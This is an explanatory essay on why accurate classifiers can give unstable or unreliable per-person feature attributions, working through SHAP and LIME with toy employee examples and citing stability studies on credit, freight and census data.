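# When an accurate classifier gives unreliable reasons for individual decisions

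## What accuracy measures and what an individual explanation claims

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into classes. Banks use classifiers to separate applicants who will probably repay a loan from those who probably won't, and personnel departments use them to flag employees who may resign. Most classifiers learn their rules from past records, and the result is often too long for anyone to read through because a single model may combine several hundred decision trees. People who must act on a prediction, or who are affected by it, usually want a reason for it. Explanation methods give the reason as a feature attribution, a list of numbers representing how much each input feature (such as pay or length of service) contributed to the prediction for one instance, meaning one applicant or employee.

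A classifier's prediction about a person can be correct even when the reason given for it is unreliable. Suppose a classifier scores employees for their risk of leaving. It gives 0.9 to anyone with less than two years' service, 0.7 to longer-serving employees who work overtime, and 0.1 to everyone else. It predicts that anyone who scores above 0.5 will leave. Ana has 1.2 years' service and Ben has 1.9. Both work overtime, both score 0.9, and both leave. A standard attribution method gives short service as the main reason for each prediction.

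Now suppose the personnel system stores service in whole years. Ana's 1.2 becomes 1, and nothing else changes for her. Ben's 1.9 becomes 2, and his score falls to 0.7. The classifier still correctly predicts that he will leave, but the main reason is now overtime, and length of service contributes nothing.

Real records often contain noise of this size. *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (Văduva, Oprea and Bâra, 2026) mentions incomes that are off by a few per cent through rounding, credit-inquiry counts that lag by one entry, and service dates that shift by a few months with the reporting date. The paper argues that the usual performance figures describe what a model predicts but don't measure how stable its explanations are. On one set of employee records, a classifier with an accuracy of 0.874 produced explanations with stability scores from 0.0 to 0.89, on a scale with a maximum of 1.

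### What accuracy counts

To measure accuracy, a tester sets aside labelled cases that the classifier never saw in training, runs the classifier on them and counts the correct answers. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, write this as an average:

Acc(f) = (1/n) × Σ 1[f(x) = y]

Here n is the number of test cases, f(x) is the predicted class, y is the true class, and the bracket equals 1 when the two classes match and 0 when they don't. Each person contributes only that 1 or 0 to the average. Ben counts as a 1 both before and after rounding, so neither the fall in the score nor the change of reason changes the average.

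An accuracy figure also means little without a comparison, usually with the majority-class baseline, a dummy classifier that gives everybody the most common label. The machine-learning library scikit-learn includes one called *sklearn.dummy.DummyClassifier*. In the employee records that Văduva and colleagues used, 16.1% of people had left, so a dummy that always predicts "stays" would be right about 83.9% of them. Because it ignores the input features, any sensible attribution method would give every feature a zero for every employee. A classifier can therefore reach a respectable accuracy even when there are no individual reasons for its predictions.

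Testers often add the F1 score, which exposes this kind of dummy. One class has to be the "positive" one, here the leavers. Precision is the share of predicted leavers who really left. Recall is the share of real leavers whom the classifier found. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, and Hicks, Strümke and colleagues (2022), in *On evaluation metrics for medical applications of artificial intelligence*, also give it in terms of counts:

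F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of leavers the classifier found, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of leavers it missed. Imagine 1,000 employees of whom 161 leave, and a classifier that finds 60 of them at the price of 40 false alarms:

| | Accuracy | F1, leavers positive | F1, stayers positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dummy that always answers "stays" | 0.839 | 0 | 0.91 |
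| Classifier that finds 60 leavers | 0.859 | 0.46 | 0.92 |

Accuracy barely separates the two. F1 is worth reporting because it separates them sharply, but only if the rare class is the positive one. Hicks and colleagues warn that swapping the positive and negative labels changes the F1 score even when the data and model stay the same. F1 is also computed from the same counts of right and wrong answers as accuracy, so it doesn't measure the reasons behind those answers either. The area under the ROC curve, which measures how well the model's scores rank leavers above stayers, likewise needs only outputs and labels.

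### What an attribution is a claim about

An attribution concerns the model's behaviour around one point. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, describes it as a vector that divides the credit for one prediction among the input features, usually by splitting the gap between that prediction and the output for some reference. Checking an attribution requires knowing what the model would have returned if some of Ben's inputs had been different, and a list of correct answers doesn't contain that information.

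An individual explanation is also a claim about the model only. "Overtime contributed 0.3" describes a program's arithmetic, and it doesn't follow that Ben would have stayed if the overtime had stopped. Sarpong and Commey note that attributions become causal only under assumptions about how the data arose, and that these are rarely stated and even more rarely satisfied. Judging someone's character from a prediction is a further leap. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, describe an employer who takes an accurate forecast of short tenure as a sign that an applicant lacks diligence. That inference may be unfounded even if the forecast is sound, because how long people stay also depends on working conditions and on what other jobs are available.

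### How SHAP divides up a prediction

SHAP, the most popular family of attribution methods for tabular data, comes from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. It rests on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing out the proceeds of joint work. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, explain the rule with a company whose profit depends on which employees come in that day. For every group that employee i might join, note how much the profit rises when i joins, then take a weighted average of the rises. In SHAP the features play the part of the employees and the model's output plays the part of the profit:

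φᵢ = Σ over S of [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

In this formula, φᵢ is the attribution to feature i, d is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i. The value v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are "present". The fraction weights each term by the probability that exactly the features in S would come before i if all the features were added one by one in random order.

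A model normally needs a value for every input, so an absent feature still needs one. The common solution is to take values from background data, a set of reference cases.

1. Choose the instance and the output to explain, usually the predicted probability of one class.
2. Choose the background data.
3. For a set S, keep the instance's own values for the features in S, copy the other values from a background case, and run the model. Do the same with every background case. The average output is v(S).
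4. Add feature i to S, repeat step 3, and take the difference.
5. Average these differences over all sets S, using the weights in the formula.

The attributions add up to the model's output for the instance minus its average output over the background, which Lundberg and Lee call the base value. The number of sets to consider for each feature doubles with every feature added. With the 31 features of the employee records, there are 2³⁰ sets for each feature, more than a billion, so general-purpose versions of SHAP examine a sample of them. For models made of decision trees, faster algorithms can compute exact values from the structure of the trees.

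Ben's case is small enough to work out by hand. The background here is one colleague with eight years' service and no overtime, who scores 0.1. Swapping in Ben's 1.9 years alone raises the score to 0.9, swapping in his overtime alone raises it to 0.7, and swapping in both raises it to 0.9. Length of service therefore adds 0.8 if it is swapped in first and 0.2 if second, an average of 0.5. Overtime adds 0.6 if first and nothing if second, an average of 0.3. After rounding, length of service adds nothing and overtime adds 0.6, whichever is swapped in first.

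### Why the background matters

The choice of background can look like a technical setting. A model with two inputs is enough to show that it is much more than that. Let f = x₁ · x₂, and explain its output at (1, 1), once against the background case (0, 0) and once against (0, 1):

| Features present | Background (0, 0) | Background (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 · 0 = 0 | 0 · 1 = 0 |
| x₁ only | 1 · 0 = 0 | 1 · 1 = 1 |
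| x₂ only | 0 · 1 = 0 | 0 · 1 = 0 |
| Both | 1 · 1 = 1 | 1 · 1 = 1 |
| **Attribution (x₁, x₂)** | **(1/2, 1/2)** | **(1, 0)** |

In the left-hand column, neither feature has any effect alone. Whichever comes second adds the whole 1, and each feature comes second in half of the orders, so the two get equal credit. In the right-hand column, the background case already has x₂ = 1, so setting x₂ to 1 changes nothing and x₁ gets all the credit.

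Both answers are correct. Suppose x₁ is overtime and x₂ is a long commute. Compared with a colleague who has neither, the two features share responsibility for the score. Compared with a colleague who has the same long commute, only the overtime differs. *The Explanation Game* (2019) argues that users should choose the reference cases deliberately, because they determine the contrast that the attribution describes. A background with equal numbers of both kinds of colleague would give (3/4, 1/4), and a random draw with a few more of one kind would change these values slightly. In larger models the effect can be drastic. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows a refused loan applicant whose top three reasons were all replaced on a rerun, although the model and the refusal stayed the same.

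There may be no neutral baseline. A row of zeros is a popular default, but Chen and colleagues show that the resulting attributions can depend on how a feature is coded. They explain a linear model's output for the same man using two equivalent versions of the model. Gender gets an attribution of 0 if "male" is coded as 0, and −10 if it is coded as 1, only because zero means something different in each version.

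### How LIME fits a line around one instance

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) proposed in *Why Should I Trust You?*, instead imitates the classifier near one instance with a model simple enough to read. The program makes many altered copies of the instance; for a text, it deletes words at random. It runs the classifier on each copy and records the output. It weights each copy by closeness to the original, using exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood. It then picks a handful of features with Lasso, a form of regression that pushes weak coefficients to zero, and fits a linear model to the recorded outputs by weighted least squares. The coefficients of that linear model are the explanation.

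LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g). The first term measures how badly g imitates the classifier f, with errors weighted by πₓ, and the second penalises complexity. If the classifier's output bends sharply within the neighbourhood, no straight line will imitate it well. Ribeiro and colleagues concede this and point out that one can measure the fit's error on the altered copies and show it to the user.

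SHAP and LIME are more closely related than they look. Lundberg and Lee proved that one particular weighting of the copies makes this kind of regression return Shapley values. LIME's usual weights don't produce Shapley values, and its coefficients need not add up to the prediction.

The two methods can also disagree about Ana without either being wrong. If the altered copies differ from Ana by only a few months' service, they all stay under two years and score 0.9, with or without overtime, so both coefficients of the fitted line are zero. SHAP, with the eight-year colleague as background, assigns 0.5 to length of service. The results differ because the fitted line describes small changes around Ana, while SHAP compares her with a particular colleague.

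### Why accuracy cannot certify reasons

Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell postings about Christianity from postings about atheism, and it got 94% of the held-out texts right. LIME showed it relying on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training texts, and 99% of those texts were in the atheism class. The held-out texts came from the same collection and had the same pattern, so relying on it also raised the classifier's test accuracy.

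Careful data collection can't fix this problem in general, because even perfect accuracy doesn't establish a model's reasons for its decisions. Suppose every employee joins the pension scheme on their first day, so years at the company (x₁) and years in the scheme (x₂) are equal for everyone in the data. One model outputs x₁, a second outputs x₂ and a third outputs their average. All three return the same number for every employee, so they have the same accuracy, the same F1 and the same value on any other measure that uses only outputs and labels.

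We can now explain the output for an employee with x₁ = x₂ = 3, where both features have a mean of 1. For a linear model in which absent features take background values, Lundberg and Lee's general formula reduces to wᵢ(xᵢ − mean of xᵢ), where wᵢ is the model's weight for feature i.

| Model | Output at (3, 3) | Output at (3, 1) | Attribution at (3, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 3 | 3 | (2, 0) |
| x₂ | 3 | 1 | (0, 2) |
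| (x₁ + x₂)/2 | 3 | 2 | (1, 1) |

The third column shows where the attributions come from. To calculate them, SHAP runs each model on combinations that no employee has, such as (3, 1), which would mean three years' service and one year in the pension scheme. Everyone in the test set has x₁ = x₂, and the models give the same output for all of them. The attributions therefore depend partly on outputs that accuracy doesn't measure, and a larger test set from the same company would not help.

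Features in real data are rarely identical, but many are strongly correlated, and the same thing happens to a lesser degree. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) plots an example with two correlated features in which many of the points that SHAP evaluates lie well outside the training data.

Some researchers take this as an argument against marginal (or interventional) SHAP, which fills in absent features without regard to the present ones. The alternative, conditional SHAP, uses only values that are consistent with the present features. If x₁ is 3, then x₂ must also be 3, so the calculation includes no impossible employees. In the pension example, all three models then get the same explanation, (1, 1). But for the model that outputs x₁, half the credit now goes to x₂, which that model doesn't use.

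Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, found the same effect in health records. They trained a linear model of mortality without body mass index, and conditional SHAP still gave body mass index some of the credit because it correlates with features that were in the model. They conclude that the choice between conditional and marginal SHAP depends on the purpose. A biologist looking for relevant genes may want credit to spread across correlated ones, while a bank that has to explain its own model to a refused applicant should prefer the marginal version. They tested the bank case on loans from the LendingClub platform. For each applicant, they ranked the features by attribution and reset them to their average values one after another. The predicted risk of default fell much faster when they followed the marginal ranking. The marginal version also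 suits an auditor who wants to know what a classifier did with Ben's record, although it involves running the classifier on impossible employees, whose combinations of features could not occur in reality.

Mukundan and colleagues state that when incompatible explanations imply the same observations, no number of such observations can show which explanation is true. They are writing about hidden traits of people. A trained model is easier to examine, because an auditor with access to it can run it on (3, 1) and see which of the three it is. The auditor still won't know whether service or pension membership keeps people at the company, because the two have always occurred together.

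Outside toy examples, chance often determines which of several equally accurate models is chosen. Apicella and colleagues found that neural networks that differ only in their random starting values can make the same prediction, but with explanations that attribute it to different features.

### Stable, faithful, individual

An explanation is stable if it barely changes under a variation that should not matter, and fragile if it changes substantially. It is faithful if it correctly describes what the model does at that instance. Stability and faithfulness are separate properties, though people confuse them. Ben's explanation is fragile because rounding 1.9 to 2 reverses the order of the reasons, but it is faithful both times because the classifier has a step at two years and SHAP correctly describes its behavior on each side. An explanation method that smoothed over the step would give Ben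 more stable reasons but describe the model less accurately.

It is also easy to build a program whose explanations are stable but unfaithful. One that prints "short service" for every employee is perfectly stable, but its explanation is false for anyone past two years. Less crude cases occur in practice. Hwang and colleagues found that condensing the background data into a few cluster averages made repeated SHAP runs agree better, but could move the results far from those of the full background. An explanation is reliable only if it is both stable and faithful, and an auditor has to check the two separately.

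Neither check works on a chart of global importance, which is often the only explanation a dashboard shows. Global importance usually means the average size of a feature's attributions over many people. Suppose a model uses two features, and half the staff have attributions of (2, 0) while the other half have (0, 2). The global importance is (1, 1). If retraining the model swaps the two halves' attributions, each employee is now given the other feature as the reason, but the chart still shows (1, 1). When they introduced LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues made the related point that a feature that matters a great deal overall may play no part in a given case, and vice versa.

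## Choosing what to vary: the input, the explainer, the training run or the model

An explanation can be stable under one kind of change but not another. Ben's main reason changed when the personnel system rounded his length of service. Recomputing the explanation from the same record would have given the same numbers, because the calculation had no random step. An auditor therefore has to decide which of five things to vary before measuring anything.

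| What varies | What stays fixed | Question it answers | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The input, slightly | Model and explainer | Would the reasons survive ordinary errors in this person's record? | The records contain rounding, delays or typing errors |
| The explainer's random draws | Model and input | Would a second run give the same reasons? | The explainer relies on sampling |
| The training run | Kind of model, settings, input and explainer | Would the same recipe have produced the same reasons? | The organisation retrains regularly, or kept one run out of many |
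| The kind of model | Data, input and explainer | Would another model of similar accuracy give the same reasons? | Before choosing a model, or when replacing one |
| The explanation method | Model and input | Do SHAP, LIME and other methods agree? | Before choosing a method, or when two teams use different ones |

A change in the explanation means something different in each row. If only the explainer's random draws differ, the person and the model are the same, so any change in the explanation is noise. If the input changes a little, the change in the explanation may be real, as it was for Ben. Retraining or replacing the model changes what the explanation describes, so the old and new reasons may each be right for their own model.

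*Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) makes this last point a requirement. A Rashomon set is a group of models that make similar predictions on the same data. The paper argues that explanations should reveal differences between such models, and should match when the models decide in the same way. Conditional SHAP fails this test in the pension example because its explanations would have looked perfectly stable to an auditor comparing the three models.

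A change of reasons after retraining therefore doesn't show that the explainer is faulty, but it still matters to the employee. If ten equally accurate models would have produced ten different reasons for the decision about Ana, the one she hears depends on which model the company happened to keep.

### Varying the input

The auditor makes slightly altered copies of one record, explains each copy, and compares the results with the original explanation. This check requires no retraining, so it suits almost any audit of a model already in use.

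The alterations should be about as large as the errors that occur in practice. If service dates in the personnel system are often three months off, three months is the right amount to shift them. A copy of the record with three more years of service describes a different employee, so the reasons for the decision ought to be different.

Sampling in the explainer can undermine this check. If the program draws new background data for every copy, the auditor can't tell whether the explanations differ because of record errors or sampling noise. Using the same background set and random seed (the number that starts a program's random-number generator) for all the copies removes most of the problem. Rerunning the explainer on the unaltered record first also helps. If the top reasons already change there, frequent changes among the altered copies are weak evidence that the input is responsible.

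### Rerunning the explainer

A general-purpose SHAP run randomly samples background cases and, when there are too many to try them all, combinations of features.

Hwang and colleagues measured how much these draws matter on four datasets, using decision trees, random forests, boosted trees and two kinds of neural network. They kept each trained model fixed and ran the explainer five times, each time with a new random set of 100 background cases, a size that SHAP's own tutorials often use. Five runs make ten pairs for each person, and they compared the two explanations in every pair. The least stable results came from the FT-Transformer, a neural network for tabular data:

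| Dataset | Cases | Features | Pairs with different top three | Pairs with different main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 988 | 16 | 28% | 4.4% |
| Diabetes | 392 | 8 | 30% | 5.9% |
| ACS Income | 45,960 | 8 | 24% | not reported |
| Give Me Some Credit | 45,000 | 10 | 49% | 42.9% |

On Give Me Some Credit, a dataset of borrowers' records, the main reason for the same person's result differed between two runs in more than 40% of pairs. For 67.7% of borrowers, the main reason was not the same in all five runs. It was much more stable on German Credit and Diabetes. The top three reasons on those datasets still changed in more than a quarter of pairs, but mostly in second or third place.

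The same reruns looked almost perfectly stable by Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance between two lists of attributions. Hwang and colleagues measured the share of pairs that were further apart than a reference value derived from randomly generated explanations, and it rounded to 0% for every dataset and model. Both results can be true. For example, if one run gives four features 0.050, 0.048, 0.046 and 0.044, and the next gives them 0.044, 0.046, 0.048 and 0.050, the first feature drops from first place to last and one of the top three is replaced, but the Euclidean distance is only 0.009.

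The contrast also depends on the reference values. For a dataset with ten features, the formula that Hwang and colleagues use puts the Euclidean reference at 0.125 or more, about fourteen times the movement in this example. Their random reference for the top three, based on shuffled rankings, is so low that replacing a single feature exceeds it. The figures of 24% to 49% therefore count every change in the top three, however small, and are not the share of cases in which the explanations were worse than random.

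An auditor who does only five runs can easily miss a problem. If one run in ten gives a different main reason for an applicant, all five runs will agree with a probability of about 0.9⁵, or 0.59. With twenty runs the probability falls to 0.12. But reruns can take a lot of computing time. Hwang and colleagues needed about 24 hours on a data-centre graphics processor to explain the 9,000 test cases of Give Me Some Credit a single time. With a fixed budget, many runs on a sample of people will reveal more about each person sampled than five runs on everybody, though a small sample may leave out the worst cases.

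A larger background reduces the noise. The random error of an average over background cases shrinks with the square root of their number, so using sixteen times as many cases should reduce the error to about a quarter. On Give Me Some Credit, going from 100 to 1,600 cases cut the share of pairs with a changed top three from 49% to 19%. On Diabetes, using the whole training set as background brought that share down to almost zero.

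For the two neural networks, German Credit still had changes in roughly 9% to 13% of pairs with the whole training set. These were likely due to sampling, because the dataset's 16 features have 65,536 possible combinations and the explainer tried at most 1,024. That was enough to cover every combination for the other three datasets. The difficulty grows quickly with more features. On a set of heart records with 278 features, the top three differed in 78% to 84% of pairs.

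Exact algorithms have no such noise. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, ran TreeSHAP, an exact version of SHAP for models made of decision trees, ten times on the same input and got identical values every time. An exact algorithm will always repeat its results if the background stays the same, so this test shows only that the program has no random step. Someone still has to choose the background, and an auditor can change it on purpose.

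LIME has the same weakness as sampled SHAP because it creates its altered copies at random, and the credit industry had a test for this early on. Visani, Bagli and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical stability indices for LIME*, worked with the Italian credit-information company CRIF on 56,311 loan records from several lenders. They trained boosted trees on 20 features, ran LIME ten times on the same applicant, and computed two indices from 0 to 100:

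- The Variables Stability Index is the average share of selected features that two runs have in common.
- The Coefficients Stability Index compares the sizes of the coefficients. For each feature, it takes the share of pairs of runs whose 95% confidence intervals overlap, and then averages over the features.

Both indices are hard to interpret without a baseline. LIME selected 7 of the 20 features, so two random selections would share 35% of their features on average, and a Variables Stability Index of 35 would mean no agreement beyond chance. The other index can be misleadingly high because wide intervals overlap easily, so very noisy coefficients may still score well.

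Visani and colleagues varied two LIME settings, the width of the neighbourhood and the penalty on large coefficients, for one applicant whom the model correctly classified as a good payer. One choice of settings gave consistent explanations, and another gave a different explanation on every call. A low score may therefore come from LIME's settings. Changing them is a quick first check, since each set of ten runs took about 11 seconds on a laptop. Visani and colleagues also warn that LIME's runs can agree with one another and still describe the model badly.

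### Retraining the same kind of model

A retraining check works only if something differs between the training runs. Neural networks start from random values, and each tree in a random forest uses a random sample of the records and features. Logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and converts the total into a probability, normally has a single best solution, so a new random seed doesn't change the result.

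XGBoost, a popular program for training boosted trees, has options for random sampling, but its documentation lists them as off by default. Every tree uses all the records and features, and the program drops no trees during training. The XGBoost tutorial on random forests is consistent with this, since it tells users to turn on sampling of both records and features. With the default settings, changing the seed should therefore have no effect, and a second training run should reproduce the first model. An auditor can check this by comparing the two models' scores for a few hundred people. If every score matches to the last decimal, the explanations will match too, so comparing them won't show whether they are reliable.

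In *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, Lin and Wang (2025) trained 100 XGBoost models on records of 30,000 credit-card customers in Taiwan to predict who would default the following month. The models performed almost equally well, with areas under the ROC curve between 0.774 and 0.781. Lin and Wang then ranked each model's 79 features by their total absolute SHAP values over all customers.

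The credit limit came first in 96 of the models and second in the other four. A two-month payment delay in September came second in 93. The bottom of the ranking was just as steady, but the middle varied more. The feature recording whether a customer was using revolving credit in August took 25 different ranks, from 15th to 61st.

Lin and Wang summarize the agreement between the rankings with a Kendall's W of 0.9775, where 1 means that they are all identical. Features that stay near the top or bottom in every model contribute most to this statistic, so it can be close to 1 while a feature in the middle moves by 46 places.

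These rankings are global, so they don't show how many customers would have received a different main reason. A customer's main reason can come from anywhere in the list. The feature ranked last in all 100 models marks an eight-month payment delay in April, which only two of the 30,000 customers had. Its total would be small even if it largely decided those two customers' scores. The stable top of the list is therefore little evidence that the main reason is stable for a customer whose score depends on something unusual.

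It is also unclear what Lin and Wang varied. They say they used the default settings but don't say what the seed changed. The 100 models differed, so something else must have varied, perhaps the split between training and test data. This matters when applying their result, because retraining with a new seed on the same data shows how much the reasons depend on chance in training, while retraining on new data shows how much they depend on which customers were in the sample. The second is closer to what happens when a bank retrains its model every quarter.

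Balfaqih and Arief (2026), in *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, explicitly varied the data. They trained six models to predict whether medical supplies would travel by air or by surface transport, and repeated the explanation step with twenty random splits of the records. They measured the overlap between two top-five feature lists by dividing the number of shared features by the number of distinct features across both lists. Two lists that share four features score 4/6, or 0.67, and two that share three score 3/7, or 0.43. Across the repetitions, the average overlap was 0.80 for boosted trees, 0.76 for random forests and only 0.38 for a small neural network.

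The order of the models reversed when Balfaqih and Arief compared the full rankings of all 47 features. Logistic regression came out best, with a rank correlation of 0.92, while the tree models had only 0.76 to 0.79. (A rank correlation is 1 if two orders are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated.) The tree models gave almost no importance to most features, and the order among those was close to random. An auditor interested in the reasons people receive should compare the top of the list. These rankings are global too, and they include some noise from other sources, because each repetition also changed the background and the 100 shipments being explained.

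To separate the effect of training from the effect of the explainer, an auditor needs to vary each while holding the other fixed. Hwang and colleagues retrained the models with different seeds while keeping the explainer's seed fixed, then compared the results with their reruns of the explainer on a fixed model. Retraining generally changed the explanations more than rerunning the explainer did on German Credit and Diabetes, which have fewer than a thousand cases each, but less on the two large datasets. The pattern is plausible, since a small training set leaves more room for different models, but it rests on four datasets and has exceptions. It also depends on the background of 100 cases. A larger background would reduce the variation from the explainer and might make retraining the larger source of variation on the large datasets too.

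An organisation can use the comparison to decide where to direct its effort. If the explainer causes most of the variation in the reasons, more computing time will help. If training causes most of it, even an exact explainer would still give different reasons for each new model.

Requiring the models to be closer in accuracy may not help either. Apicella and colleagues varied how close to the best accuracy a neural network had to come to count as near-optimal. On their image datasets, the agreement between the networks' attributions hardly changed. When they varied only the networks' starting values, fewer networks came near the best accuracy, but their attributions often agreed less than when other sources of randomness were varied.

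The disagreement can extend to the signs of the attributions as well as their order. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) cites 2022 work by Brunet and colleagues in which models with nearly identical accuracy gave attributions of opposite sign to the same feature. Long service could then count toward a prediction of leaving in one model and against it in the other. According to the 2026 paper, no diagnostic existed to predict when this would happen. An auditor should therefore compare both the signs and the ranks of the main attributions after retraining.

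### Switching to another kind of model

Different kinds of model can reach the same prediction in different ways. In Ben's classifier, the effect of overtime depends on length of service, so the attribution to overtime doubled after rounding. Logistic regression gives overtime a fixed weight, so everyone who works overtime gets the same attribution for it on the scale where the model adds up its inputs, regardless of length of service. It could still predict that both Ana and Ben will leave.

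Thackshanaramana tested how often this happens on 24 datasets from finance, medicine, criminal justice and other fields. The experiment went as follows:

1. Train five models on each dataset: four kinds of tree model (XGBoost, LightGBM, CatBoost and a random forest) and a logistic regression. Repeat with three seeds, for 360 models in all.
2. Keep only the test cases for which all five models predict the same class. On average, 68.3% of the cases passed.
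3. Compute SHAP values for each of these cases with all five models.
4. Compare the models in pairs by rank correlation. Five models make ten pairs, and the total came to 93,510 comparisons.

The rank correlation was below 0.5 in 35.4% of the comparisons, which Thackshanaramana calls an "Explanation Lottery". The correlation averaged 0.676 between two tree models and 0.415 between a tree model and a logistic regression.

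The overall rate depends on which models went into the experiment. Six of the ten pairs consist of two tree models, and these average 0.676. The other four pair a tree model with the logistic regression and average 0.415. The overall average of 0.572 reflects this mix, and a second linear model would have changed it. The rate also varied greatly between datasets. It was 12.3% for a set of banknote measurements with four features and 61.4% for a text dataset with 856.

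Many of the differences affected the reasons a person would see. In 76.8% of the comparisons, at least one of the top three features differed, and in 8.0% none of the three matched. For COMPAS, a set of records about defendants' risk of reoffending, the main reason for a high-risk classification was prior convictions with XGBoost and age with logistic regression. Thackshanaramana also examined 200 people in census records for whom both models predicted the same income class, and the top three features differed for 99.5% of them. These were typically marital status, relationship and occupation for XGBoost, and education, sex and age for logistic regression, so only an audit of the logistic regression would have raised the question of sex discrimination.

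Thackshanaramana concludes that the kind of model drives the disagreement, and supports this with an experiment on 20 datasets in which all models had the same training and test data. Two XGBoost models with different seeds had a rank correlation of 1.000, with no variation, while XGBoost and logistic regression had a correlation of 0.369. Thackshanaramana calls this the central result because it seems to rule out chance in training as a cause.

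Changing the seed probably didn't change the XGBoost model. Thackshanaramana used default settings for the main experiment, and under those settings the seed has no effect. If they also applied here, the value of 1.000 came from comparing a model with a copy of itself. Copies would score exactly 1.000 with zero spread over 20 datasets, but models that had really been trained differently would be very unlikely to. Logistic regression also scored 1.000 against itself, for the same reason. A fairer comparison would enable random sampling of records and features, or train each model on a different random sample of the training data.

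In another part of the same paper, training does involve chance. Pairs of neural networks had an average correlation of 0.552, and the correlation fell below 0.5 in 34.4% of cases. The average between tree models and linear models in that experiment was 0.525, so two networks of the same kind differed almost as much as a tree model and a linear one. Thackshanaramana acknowledges that this doesn't fit neatly with the main claim.

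Some of the gap between 0.676 and 0.415 may come from the SHAP algorithms. Thackshanaramana explained the tree models with TreeSHAP and the logistic regression with KernelSHAP, a sampling version that works for any model. Every comparison between two tree models therefore used one algorithm, while every comparison between a tree model and the logistic regression used two. These algorithms can treat absent features differently. KernelSHAP copies their values from background data, while the usual form of TreeSHAP relies on how many training cases went down each branch of the tree. As the pension example showed, two rules for absent features can give different attributions for the same model.

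Repeating the experiment with LIME, which treats all models alike, gave a result in the same direction. On five datasets, the average correlation was 0.658 for two tree models and 0.580 for a tree and a linear model, so the gap shrank from 0.261 to 0.078. Thackshanaramana attributes this to LIME fitting a straight line to every model, which smooths away some of the differences. That is reasonable, but removing the mismatch between TreeSHAP and KernelSHAP would also have narrowed the gap, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

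The models were also less alike than "prediction-equivalent" suggests, because they had to agree only on the predicted class of the case in question. One model may give a defendant a 51% risk and another 95%, so SHAP divides up very different scores. Average accuracy was 0.827 for XGBoost and 0.792 for logistic regression, a difference that would matter to many lenders.

Thackshanaramana also offers a proof that the gap will persist however much data there is, provided that some features interact, as overtime and length of service do in Ben's classifier. The half about linear models is convincing, since their attributions can't express an interaction. The other half is that two tree models which agree on more and more data must end up with the same attributions, which isn't true of marginal SHAP. In the pension example, two trees that split on different features would agree on every employee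 and still get different attributions.

Balfaqih and Arief's freight study avoids the mismatch of algorithms because they explained all six models with the same version of Kernel SHAP. The models' accuracy ranged from 83.3% to 86.8%. The top five features of two models had an average overlap of 0.44, or about three shared features, and individual pairs ranged from 0.11 to 1.00. The linear model and the smaller neural networks mostly relied on the destination country, while the tree models and the largest network relied on quantity, price and weight, so a freight manager would draw different lessons from the two groups.

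Balfaqih and Arief also checked whether the reasons were faithful. When they replaced the five features that SHAP ranked highest with average values, the predicted probabilities moved by 18.3 percentage points, compared with 4.7 for five random features. The models therefore did use the features that SHAP ranked highest, and the disagreement was mostly between the models themselves.

Together, the two studies give good grounds for expecting different kinds of model to give different reasons, even when their accuracy is similar. They don't establish how large the effect is, since estimates of the gap range from 0.078 with LIME to 0.631 in the experiment with doubtful controls. Models of the same kind can also give different reasons. Swapping XGBoost for LightGBM or CatBoost, which are also boosted trees, gave an average correlation of only about 0.72. The check is most useful to an organisation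 before it commits to a model, when it already has several candidates and can compare them easily.

### Switching the explanation method

The oldest of these debates is about what happens when two methods explain the same prediction of the same model. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) gave it its name. The researchers interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method, and 21 had seen the methods disagree. The interviewees generally ignored differences in the size of the attributions, because LIME's coefficients and SHAP's contributions are on different scales. They were concerned when the methods gave different top features, a different order of features, or opposite signs.

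Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on datasets including COMPAS and German Credit. Two were LIME and KernelSHAP, and the other four use the gradient, the rate at which a neural network's output changes as each input changes. For a neural network trained on COMPAS, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods produced opposite rankings (a negative rank correlation) for several defendants. Disagreement was stronger on German Credit, which has twenty features compared with seven in COMPAS. It was at least as strong for the neural network as for logistic regression.

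The methods agreed well only when they computed similar quantities. The plain gradient agreed well with SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of slightly altered copies of the instance. Multiplying the gradient by the input's value gave results close to those of Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients on the way from a reference case to the instance. Agreement between these two groups was poor. LIME and SHAP, which disagreed about Ana, also compute different quantities.

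For this reason, a disagreement between methods shouldn't count as instability. It means somebody has to decide which question the explanation should answer, such as how the score would respond to a small change or how this employee differs from a typical colleague. Agreement is also weak evidence if the methods are closely related.

People rarely make this decision on principle. Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of conflicting explanations to about two dozen researchers and practitioners and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or didn't know what to do. A company that leaves the choice open also lets its staff pick whichever explanation is most convenient. It is safer to fix the method, the background and the settings in writing before anyone sees the results.

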